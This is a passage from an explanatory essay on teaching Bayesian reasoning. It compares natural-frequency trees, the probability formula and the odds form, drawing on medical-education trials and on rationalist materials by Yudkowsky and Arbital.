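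Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer attributed the advantage to evolution. The training results do not require that explanation. A method with fewer and more obvious steps should be easier to remember anyway, and Sirota's students did equally well with problems about chances.

### Harder problems

Real diagnosis often involves several tests, and in 1998 the psychologist Dominic Massaro questioned whether natural frequencies would help with even two. Hoffrage and colleagues later gave 64 medical students in Berlin four harder problems, which involved unclear test results, two possible diseases, or two or three tests. Without training, the students solved 7% of the problems when the information was given as probabilities and 45% when it was given as natural frequencies.

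A second test adds another layer to the tree. Of 10,000 women, 100 have breast cancer, 80 of those have a positive mammogram, and 76 of the 80 also have a positive ultrasound. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 have a positive mammogram, and 38 of those also have a positive ultrasound. So 76 of the 114 women with two positive results, or two in three, have cancer.

In a second experiment, 78 other medical students read a two-page explanation of the basic mammography problem and then tried two of the harder problems.

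| What the explanation taught | Format of the harder problems | Correct with an unclear result | Correct with two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting probabilities into the formula | Probabilities | 18% | 22% |
| Translating probabilities into a frequency tree | Probabilities | 40% | 40% |
| Building a tree from natural frequencies | Natural frequencies | 73% | 81% |

Students could consult the explanation as they worked, so the experiment tested whether they could extend a method, not whether they would remember it. Representation training again did better than rule training, but the largest difference was between students who had to translate percentages into counts and those who received counts from the start. A doctor who reads a test manual usually finds percentages and, like the middle group, has to translate them. Manufacturers might therefore help doctors more by printing counts than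 medical schools can by teaching translation.

Trees also become impractical as the number of tests grows. Hoffrage and colleagues calculate that with ten tests the lowest layer would contain 2,048 numbers. Many of these would represent combinations so rare that nobody could estimate their frequency reliably.

### Trials in which the formula did as well

The largest challenge to representation training comes from a South Korean study, *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students’ estimation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024). It randomly assigned 231 medical students to watch a 15-minute video on either frequency trees or the formula. All the problems gave probabilities and had four possible answers. The students answered 69% of them correctly before the video, far more than in the German studies. Immediately afterwards, the two groups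 scored 87% and 86%. A month later, the tree group scored 72% and the formula group 68%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Earlier schooling seemed to matter. About 60% of the students had already taken a class on test accuracy, which in Korea usually means learning the formula.

| Earlier class | Video | Before | Just after | A month later | Non-medical problems, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
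| No | Tree | 69% | 87% | 75% | 83% |
| No | Formula | 69% | 87% | 59% | 66% |
| Yes | Tree | 68% | 87% | 71% | 71% |
| Yes | Formula | 70% | 85% | 74% | 75% |

Students new to the subject remembered the tree better and applied it better to problems about defective goods and tax returns. For those who already knew the formula, the choice of video made no clear difference. Among those who watched the tree video, only 28% of students with earlier schooling went on to draw trees, compared with 50% of newcomers. Weber and colleagues saw something similar in Regensburg, where students given counts converted them back into probabilities. Kim and colleagues conclude that medical schools should teach trees before the formula.

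That advice is reasonable, but it depends on comparisons within subgroups, which are prone to chance findings. The overall result doesn't prove that the methods are equal either, because with the 176 students who completed the follow-up, the trial had only a 25% chance of detecting a small difference. The formula video also used a table of counts to explain where the formula comes from, so both groups learned something about frequencies. The trial is evidence against the view that the formula is bad to teach, but it is weaker evidence about teaching the formula without counts, as rule training did in the earlier studies.

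With either method, no group in the table did significantly better a month after the video than before it. The follow-up questions were different, and students answered them at home instead of in a supervised computer room, so some of the decline may reflect less effort. Still, 15 minutes of either method may not be enough to produce a lasting gain.

Other recent studies suggest that preparation matters more than the early experiments implied. Fenwick and colleagues describe a trial by Steib and colleagues with 515 law and medical students, who took one of four computer courses or none. Three courses used natural frequencies and the fourth used a probability tree. All four improved performance, but students who had done well in mathematics gained more. In a study by Kunzelmann and colleagues, advanced medical students worked from diagrams that already contained all the relevant numbers. They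 solved 70% to 73% of the problems when the diagrams showed probabilities and about 80% with natural frequencies. Much of the advantage of frequencies disappears when students know what the quantities mean and do not have to calculate them.

Pighin and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent effect of teaching may come from practice. They compared adults who only practised solving problems with two groups that also had light training. One group saw the key words and numbers highlighted and learned after each answer whether it was right. The other had the same feedback and also watched a 32-second animation of the population splitting into groups. Neither did consistently better than the adults who only practised. In the practice groups, 59% of answers about positive results and 67% of those about negative results were still correct 8 to 10 days later.

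This weakens before-and-after results such as the gynaecologists', which have no comparison group. It does not explain why one trained group did better than another in Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's study, since both groups practised. Pighin and colleagues also gave every problem in natural frequencies and taught no method of solution, so their experiment cannot show whether it is better to teach trees or formulas. The evidence on practice is mixed. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage reanalysed their Salzburg data and found that students had done slightly better on the first problem than on the other 29.

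Because many of their participants were wrong but fairly confident, Hefter and colleagues suggest starting lessons with the common mistake. A teacher would first state the belief that a positive result on a sensitive test means the patient is probably ill, then explain why it is false and work through an example. Such refutations have helped with other misconceptions, but Hefter and colleagues have not yet tested them on this one.

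### Risk literacy

Gigerenzer came to see interpreting test results as part of a broader skill he calls risk literacy, the ability to understand and communicate uncertain information. In 2009 he became director of the new Harding Center for Risk Literacy in Berlin, which promotes clearer health statistics.

One of the main concerns of this training is the difference between relative and absolute risk. Health organisations have told women that mammography screening reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%. Many people take this to mean that screening saves 25 of every 100 women who attend. In Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's figures, 4 of every 1,000 women die of breast cancer within ten years without screening, compared with 3 of every 1,000 with it. That is a relative reduction of 25% but an absolute reduction of 1 in 1,000. Both numbers are correct, but the relative one is less informative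 because it would be the same if deaths fell from 400 to 300 per 1,000.

Survival rates can mislead even people who read them carefully. Suppose a cancer kills everyone in a group at age 70. If doctors discover it from symptoms at 67, nobody survives five years after the diagnosis. If they find it through screening at 60, everybody does, although they all still die at 70. Screening also finds slow tumours that would never have caused harm, and people with them count as survivors. The center therefore recommends mortality rates, which count deaths from the disease among everyone in the group, regardless of whether or when they were diagnosed.

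The center applies these principles in fact boxes, short tables that show the benefits and harms of a treatment or screening programme as counts. A typical box compares outcomes for 1,000 people who have the treatment and 1,000 who do not. Normalised frequencies also use groups of equal size, which makes the mammography problem harder, but equal groups are harmless here because the reader only has to compare them and does not have to infer the chance of disease from a test result.

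Researchers at the center developed the Quick Risk Test, a short multiple-choice test of whether medical students understand concepts such as predictive values, relative risks and survival rates. A medical school can use it to find out what its students know and whether a course has helped.

Hoffrage and colleagues list the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, and Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists among the bodies that recommend natural frequencies. They also report that the United Kingdom's school syllabus includes natural frequencies.

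### Whether better answers lead to better decisions

All of these training trials measured answers to written problems that supplied every number needed, and none observed doctors treating patients. In practice, a doctor has to decide which base rate applies, and usually has to consider the patient's symptoms and history as well as a test result. Hefter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own problems and warn against treating the scores as a measure of overall diagnostic competence.

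A doctor may also learn the method and never use it. Of the 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf, 26 said that they very seldom or never took statistical information into account when they interpreted a test. Even a better estimate may not change the decision. A doctor who thinks that a positive stool test means a 50% chance of bowel cancer and a colleague who knows that it means 5% will probably both recommend a colonoscopy. But they would tell the patient very different things, and the HIV counsellors' errors show that patients are misinformed in practice as well as in laboratory exercises.

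Some evidence from law suggests that the format of numbers can affect a decision. Hoffrage and colleagues gave law students and qualified lawyers information about DNA evidence. Correct inferences rose from 3% with probabilities to 45% with natural frequencies, and participants who received probabilities were more likely to convict. The experiment used written cases and tested a change of format rather than a training course.

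The most direct evidence about medical decisions concerns a method that involves no Bayesian calculation. Green and Mehr studied 89 patients with severe chest pain, whom doctors had to classify as being at high or low risk of a heart attack, and devised a short series of questions for doing so. A patient with a particular change in the electrocardiogram counts as high risk. A patient without it counts as low risk if chest pain is not the main complaint. Anyone else counts as high risk if they have at least one symptom from a short list, and as low risk otherwise. Green and Mehr reported that this method was more accurate than both the physicians' own judgement and a standard statistical model. It put 50 patients in the high-risk group, including all 15 who had a heart attack. Data from these same patients determined the order of the questions, so the method might do less well with new patients.

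## How rationalists teach Bayes, and what the evidence says about it

Rationalist teaching adopted natural frequencies early. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning* (2003) opens with the mammography problem and cites the 1995 paper. Yudkowsky, whose essays on rationality led to LessWrong, wrote it for people who had heard friends talk excitedly about Bayes' rule, looked it up and found only an equation. An abridged version, Read the Sequences' *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, is part of a collection of those essays.

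Yudkowsky solves the problem with counts of women and gives the formula only near the end. He had tried starting with it, but found that learners mixed up which probability belonged where. He advises anyone who still loses track to forget the equation and picture the groups. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had recommended much the same thing when they proposed teaching representations instead of rules.

He wrote that natural frequencies raise the share of people who reason correctly to around half, which "probably won't be enough" for real doctors and patients. In the full essay, he also suggests presenting all medical statistics in this form. He says this might be cheating in a maths textbook, but with doctors "you want to cheat". Later studies support his caution, with an average success rate of 24%.

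### What the essay reports about 1995

Yudkowsky defines natural frequencies correctly, as counts that carry the prior with them. His summary of the results is less accurate.

| Yudkowsky's summary | What Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found in 1995 |
|---|---|
| About 15% of doctors solve the ordinary version | Students solved 16% of problems in the ordinary probability format |
| 46% of doctors solve it with natural frequencies | Students solved 46% of problems with natural frequencies |
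| Doctors do somewhat better with "800 out of 1,000" and "96 out of 1,000" than with percentages | They did not test this wording, and percentages of a group did no better than single-case probabilities |

Calling the students doctors did little harm. He also cites two studies of medical staff for the 15% figure, and the physicians whom Gigerenzer and Hoffrage later tested did no better than the students.

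The last row matters more to a teacher. "800 out of 1,000" is a normalised frequency, so by the computational argument it should help no more than a percentage does. Yudkowsky's explanation was that a phrase like "1 out of 100 women" encourages people to picture actual women. But picturing the 800 beside the 96 leads to the wrong answer. Someone who learns from the essay that whole numbers are a step towards natural frequencies has missed why natural frequencies work.

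Yudkowsky also wrote that people "rapidly forget Bayesian methods once the tutoring is over". Two years earlier, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer had reported that students who learned to draw frequency trees were still using them successfully after five weeks.

### From counts to odds

A notice at the top of the original essay now directs readers to a newer guide instead. Yudkowsky and others wrote that guide, *Bayes' rule*, for Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics. The guide's basic course has three lessons, which start with counts and end with the odds form.

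In Arbital's *Frequency diagrams*, a nurse screens students for an invented disease, Diseasitis. Of 100 students, 20 are sick, and 18 of those test positive. Of the 80 healthy students, 24 test positive. A student who tests positive therefore has an 18 in 42 chance of being sick, or 43%. This is natural-frequency teaching, but the lesson introduces it as the "hard way" to solve the problem. A footnote cites Eddy's 1982 chapter as evidence that counts help people reason, but Eddy stated the mammography problem in probabilities.

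Yudkowsky (2016), in *Waterfall diagrams and relative odds*, illustrates the easier way with a waterfall. Each second, 20 gallons of red water and 80 gallons of blue flow towards a pool, and 90% of the red and 30% of the blue reach it. Doubling both streams or halving both percentages would not change the mixture in the pool, so only the ratio between the streams and the ratio between the percentages matter. The ratio of red to blue is 1:4 at the top, and red water is 3 times as likely as blue to reach the pool. Multiplying 1:4 by 3:1 gives 3:4, so red makes up 3/7 of the water in the pool, which is again 43%.

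Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, then states the general form:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a positive test, it is the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate. The proof of the odds form uses two products. The share of people who are sick times the hit rate is the share who are sick and test positive, and the share who are healthy times the false-positive rate is the share who are healthy and test positive. The ratio of the first product to the second is the posterior odds. In the Diseasitis problem the products are 0.18 and 0.24, which correspond to the 18 and 24 students from before, so the odds form is a frequency tree with the common factors cancelled.

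Cancelling those factors discards information needed to interpret a negative result. In the 2003 essay, Yudkowsky compares a mammogram with a test that has a hit rate of 8% and a false-positive rate of 0.96%. Both have a likelihood ratio of 8.3 for a positive result, so a positive result on either is equally strong evidence of cancer. But a negative mammogram divides the odds of cancer by about 4.5, while a negative result on the other test hardly changes them.

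In exchange, the odds form makes it easy to add evidence. Yudkowsky's essay already used it this way on an experiment by Ward Edwards and Lawrence Phillips. One bag contains 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another contains 300 red and 700 blue. Someone tosses a coin to pick a bag, then draws 12 chips, returning each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that this is the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, which leaves odds of 2,401 to 81, or a probability of about 97%. Most people say 70% to 80%. A frequency tree with a layer for each chip would end in 8,192 groups.

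### Two positive tests, by counts and by odds

The difference appears with just two tests. Suppose a woman has a positive mammogram and then a positive result on a second test that is equally accurate and independent of the first, meaning that an error on one doesn't make an error on the other more likely.

With counts, the solver starts from the women who tested positive the first time, 8 with cancer and 95 without. The second test catches 80% of the 8, about 6 women, and wrongly flags 9.6% of the 95, about 9 women. So 6 of the 15 women with two positive results, or 40%, have cancer.

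With odds, the solver starts from 10 women with cancer to 990 without. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 9.6, which rounds to 8. One positive result makes the odds 80 to 990, and a second makes them 640 to 990. The probability of cancer is then 640 ÷ 1,630, or 39%. Without rounding, both methods give 41%.

Using counts no longer saves work when there is a second test. Someone who knows only that 8 of 10 sick women and 95 of 990 healthy women test positive has to turn those figures back into percentages before applying them to the smaller groups who tested positive the first time. With odds, the solver does the same multiplication for the second test as for the first.

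Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, tested whether students find odds easier too. They gave nearly the same numbers, presented as facts about a virus, to 167 medical students in Berlin and 162 psychology students in Konstanz. Every student worked with both odds and natural frequencies, in random order. In the odds version, students read that a positive result increased the chance of infection eightfold, and they answered in odds.

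| Task | Correct with natural frequencies | Correct with odds |
|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |
| Two positive tests, among students who had solved the one-test task in that format | 10% (12 of 119) | 41% (29 of 71) |

The last row is the best evidence for the rationalists' preference. Students who understood the odds for one test could often solve the problem with a second test, whereas nine in ten of those who had solved the one-test problem with counts could not. Their most common mistake was to repeat the one-test answer. Using odds is not enough on its own, though, since almost nine in ten students who used them failed the two-test problem.

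The natural-frequency version was also harder than necessary. Schulz and colleagues gave students the counts for one test and left them to work out the rest. Medical students did far better when Hoffrage and colleagues explained the method and supplied counts for both tests. A table of counts for women who have had both tests would remove most of the difficulty, but it can be made only if someone has collected the data.

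Odds also led to mistakes of their own. About a third of the wrong answers to the one-test problem had the correct 80 but the wrong second number, such as 80 to 920. Those students had probably made the two sides add up to 1,000, treating odds as a share of a whole. Some Arbital readers had similar difficulty. In comments under the waterfall lesson, several were unsure how to turn odds into a probability, and one insisted that the odds of 18:24 should be 18:42, which treats them as a share of everyone who tests positive. The students in the trial rated odds as much harder to understand than natural frequencies, though a commenter on a LessWrong post, *Shortest Goddamn Bayes Guide Ever*, was more optimistic and said that drinkers in pubs routinely work out odds of 3:2. The students also judged the same test to be more accurate when they read about it in odds, so "eightfold" may give patients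 too favourable an impression.

Teaching both formats seems sensible on this evidence, since about 10% of the students solved the one-test problem only with odds. The best order is less clear. Students who had met similar problems before did particularly well with natural frequencies but worse with odds than newcomers did. Schulz and colleagues suspect that practising one method interferes with using another. If so, Arbital's sequence has a drawback. However, the students reported their own experience, and the experienced ones may have differed from the newcomers in other ways. The trial also compared the two formats without testing the rationalists' lessons. It taught the students nothing and gave them the likelihood ratio, which Arbital's readers learn to derive.

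### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying likelihood ratios is so easy that people do it when they shouldn't. The lesson on combining evidence in Arbital's *Bayes' rule* describes a rationality workshop where people bet on whether two participants were romantically involved. One had taken the other to a museum and, on another day, to see their workplace. A bettor estimated that each outing was 12 times as likely for a couple as for strangers, multiplied by 12 twice, and became almost certain of a romance, but the two were childhood acquaintances.

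The outings were not independent. Two people who have already visited a museum together, for whatever reason, are more likely than strangers to visit a workplace together. The bettor should have asked how many times more likely the second outing was for a couple than for a pair of friends who had already gone on the first. That ratio might be only slightly above 1.

Medical tests can overlap in the same way. A harmless cyst that causes one false alarm may cause another on a repeat mammogram, so the likelihood ratio for the second result may be far below 8. Natural frequencies have an advantage here if they come from patients who had both tests. Among healthy women with one positive result, the number who test positive again already reflects any overlap, so a doctor who uses that count does not need to consider whether the tests are independent. Invented counts do not have this advantage.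 In the worked example, the count of 9 healthy women with two positive results depends on the same assumption of independence as the second multiplication by 8.

### Beliefs about a single case

Rationalists mostly want to use Bayes' rule on questions for which nobody has counts. An example in *Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) is a murder committed by either Professor Plum or Miss Scarlet. The odds of Plum to Scarlet start at 1:2, but the murderer used a lead pipe, which Plum would be 10 times as likely as Scarlet to choose. The odds become 10:2, or 5 to 1 that Plum did it. There is no population of similar murders to take these numbers from. Yudkowsky doesn't need one, because he defines a probability as a degree of belief. A patient is either sick or healthy, and the 43% describes what an observer who doesn't know which should believe. Gigerenzer, as the earlier dispute showed, doubts that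 probability theory sets any general standard for such judgements.

The arithmetic can always be done with counts. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* describes a volunteer whose date, rated a 96% match by a dating site, cancelled without explanation. She put the odds that such a match was worth seeing at 2:5, and thought that a man not worth seeing was 3 times as likely to cancel. Multiplying 2:5 by 1:3 gives odds of 2:15 that her date was worth seeing. With counts, she could imagine 70 such matches, 20 worth seeing and 50 not. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second cancelled, 17 men would cancel, 2 of them worth seeing.

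Imagining a group probably makes the sum easier. If nested sets explain most of the benefit of natural frequencies, it should matter little that the 70 men are fictional. But Gigerenzer and Hoffrage pointed out that counts also reveal the size of the sample, and so how far to trust the estimate. A physician who has seen a symptom in 8 of 10 patients has less evidence than one who has seen it in 800 of 1,000. Invented counts don't show how reliable an estimate is, since the volunteer could have imagined 70,000 men without improving hers.

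She would also have to decide which men to count. The reference class might be everyone the site rated at 96%, men with a similar profile, or men who had cancelled on her before. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples, and different classes may lead to different answers. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which class to use. Doctors face the same problem, but they can at least look up the base rates for the different classes. The volunteer arrived at her prior by combining her experience of earlier matches with the details of the man's profile, which is reasonable but doesn't involve counting cases.

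Imagining a reference class is still useful because it prompts people to ask what usually happens in similar cases. The risk is that they later forget the numbers were guesses.

### Known risks and uncertainty

Gigerenzer objects more broadly to Bayes' rule as a general habit of mind. He distinguishes risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. A screening programme with good statistics is close to risk, while most decisions about careers, politics or relationships involve uncertainty. Under uncertainty, he argues, a simple rule that ignores most of the information can do better than an elaborate calculation.

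Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had begun to take this view in their 1995 paper. They expected people to use simple strategies for problems with several interdependent clues, and cited work in which one such strategy was as accurate as supposedly optimal methods. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person using this strategy checks the clues in order of reliability and bases the decision on the first that distinguishes the cities, such as whether one is the capital. A full Bayesian treatment of ten yes-or-no clues that may depend on one another requires a probability for each of 1,024 combinations under each hypothesis. With few data, most of those estimates will be poor. The simple strategy is less exposed to such errors because it needs only a rough ranking of the clues.

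Bayesians can reply that people who don't state a prior still have one, and that writing it down lets them and others examine it. The volunteer had been going back and forth between a bad sign and a possible good excuse. Writing down her estimates showed her that they already settled the matter. They also show how wrong her prior would have to be for the cancellation to leave the chances even. Given her view of cancellations, the prior odds would have to be 3:1 in the man's favour instead of 2:5.

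The method can expose a mistake without any numbers. In 1942 Earl Warren, later governor of California, told a congressional hearing that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign", because it suggested that they were waiting for the right moment. Arbital uses the psychologist Robyn Dawes's analysis of this claim. Secret saboteurs might well lie low, but an absence of sabotage is even more likely if there are no saboteurs. The likelihood ratio for a conspiracy is therefore below 1, so the absence of sabotage could only be evidence against one.

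These replies defend Bayes' rule as a check on reasoning, while Gigerenzer objects to using it as a procedure for reaching decisions, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Arbital's guide itself describes Bayesian reasoning as an ideal that nobody can fully reach. The practical disagreement is over what to teach someone who has little data and must decide soon. Green and Mehr's questions for patients with chest pain support Gigerenzer, but they outperformed doctors' unaided judgement and one statistical model, not a careful Bayesian analysis. A simple rule also relies on assumptions. Whoever ranks the clues has to know which are reliable, and people using the rule can't tell from it when that changes.

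### Judgement outside textbook problems

LessWrong now hosts the Arbital guide, and Yudkowsky and other editors revised *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* as recently as August 2025. It is meant partly for "human beings trying to think". Their being able to solve the mammography problem would not show that learning Bayes' rule helps them think.

Arbital's main evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. Many of them know Bayes' rule, but Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that they "rarely crunch the numbers so explicitly". In their account, the habit of adjusting a forecast often and in proportion to the evidence matters more. Arbital treats this as some evidence that understanding the rule improves intuitive judgement. The evidence is weak because superforecasters are also unusually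 numerate, and numerate people may both learn Bayes' rule and forecast well without the rule improving their forecasts.

Training experiments in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project avoid that problem. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that volunteers randomly assigned to a short course in probabilistic reasoning made more accurate geopolitical forecasts than volunteers who had no training. The questions concerned real events whose outcomes nobody yet knew, so this improvement is much closer to what rationalists hope for than better answers to mammogram problems would be.

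However, the course also taught people how to find comparable past cases, when to revise a forecast, how to combine different estimates and how to learn from mistakes. The experiments cannot separate the effect of Bayes' rule from the effect of these other lessons, and they did not compare teaching the rule in odds with teaching it in natural frequencies. Some of the gain may have come from looking up how often similar events had happened before, which both Gigerenzer and Yudkowsky would recommend.
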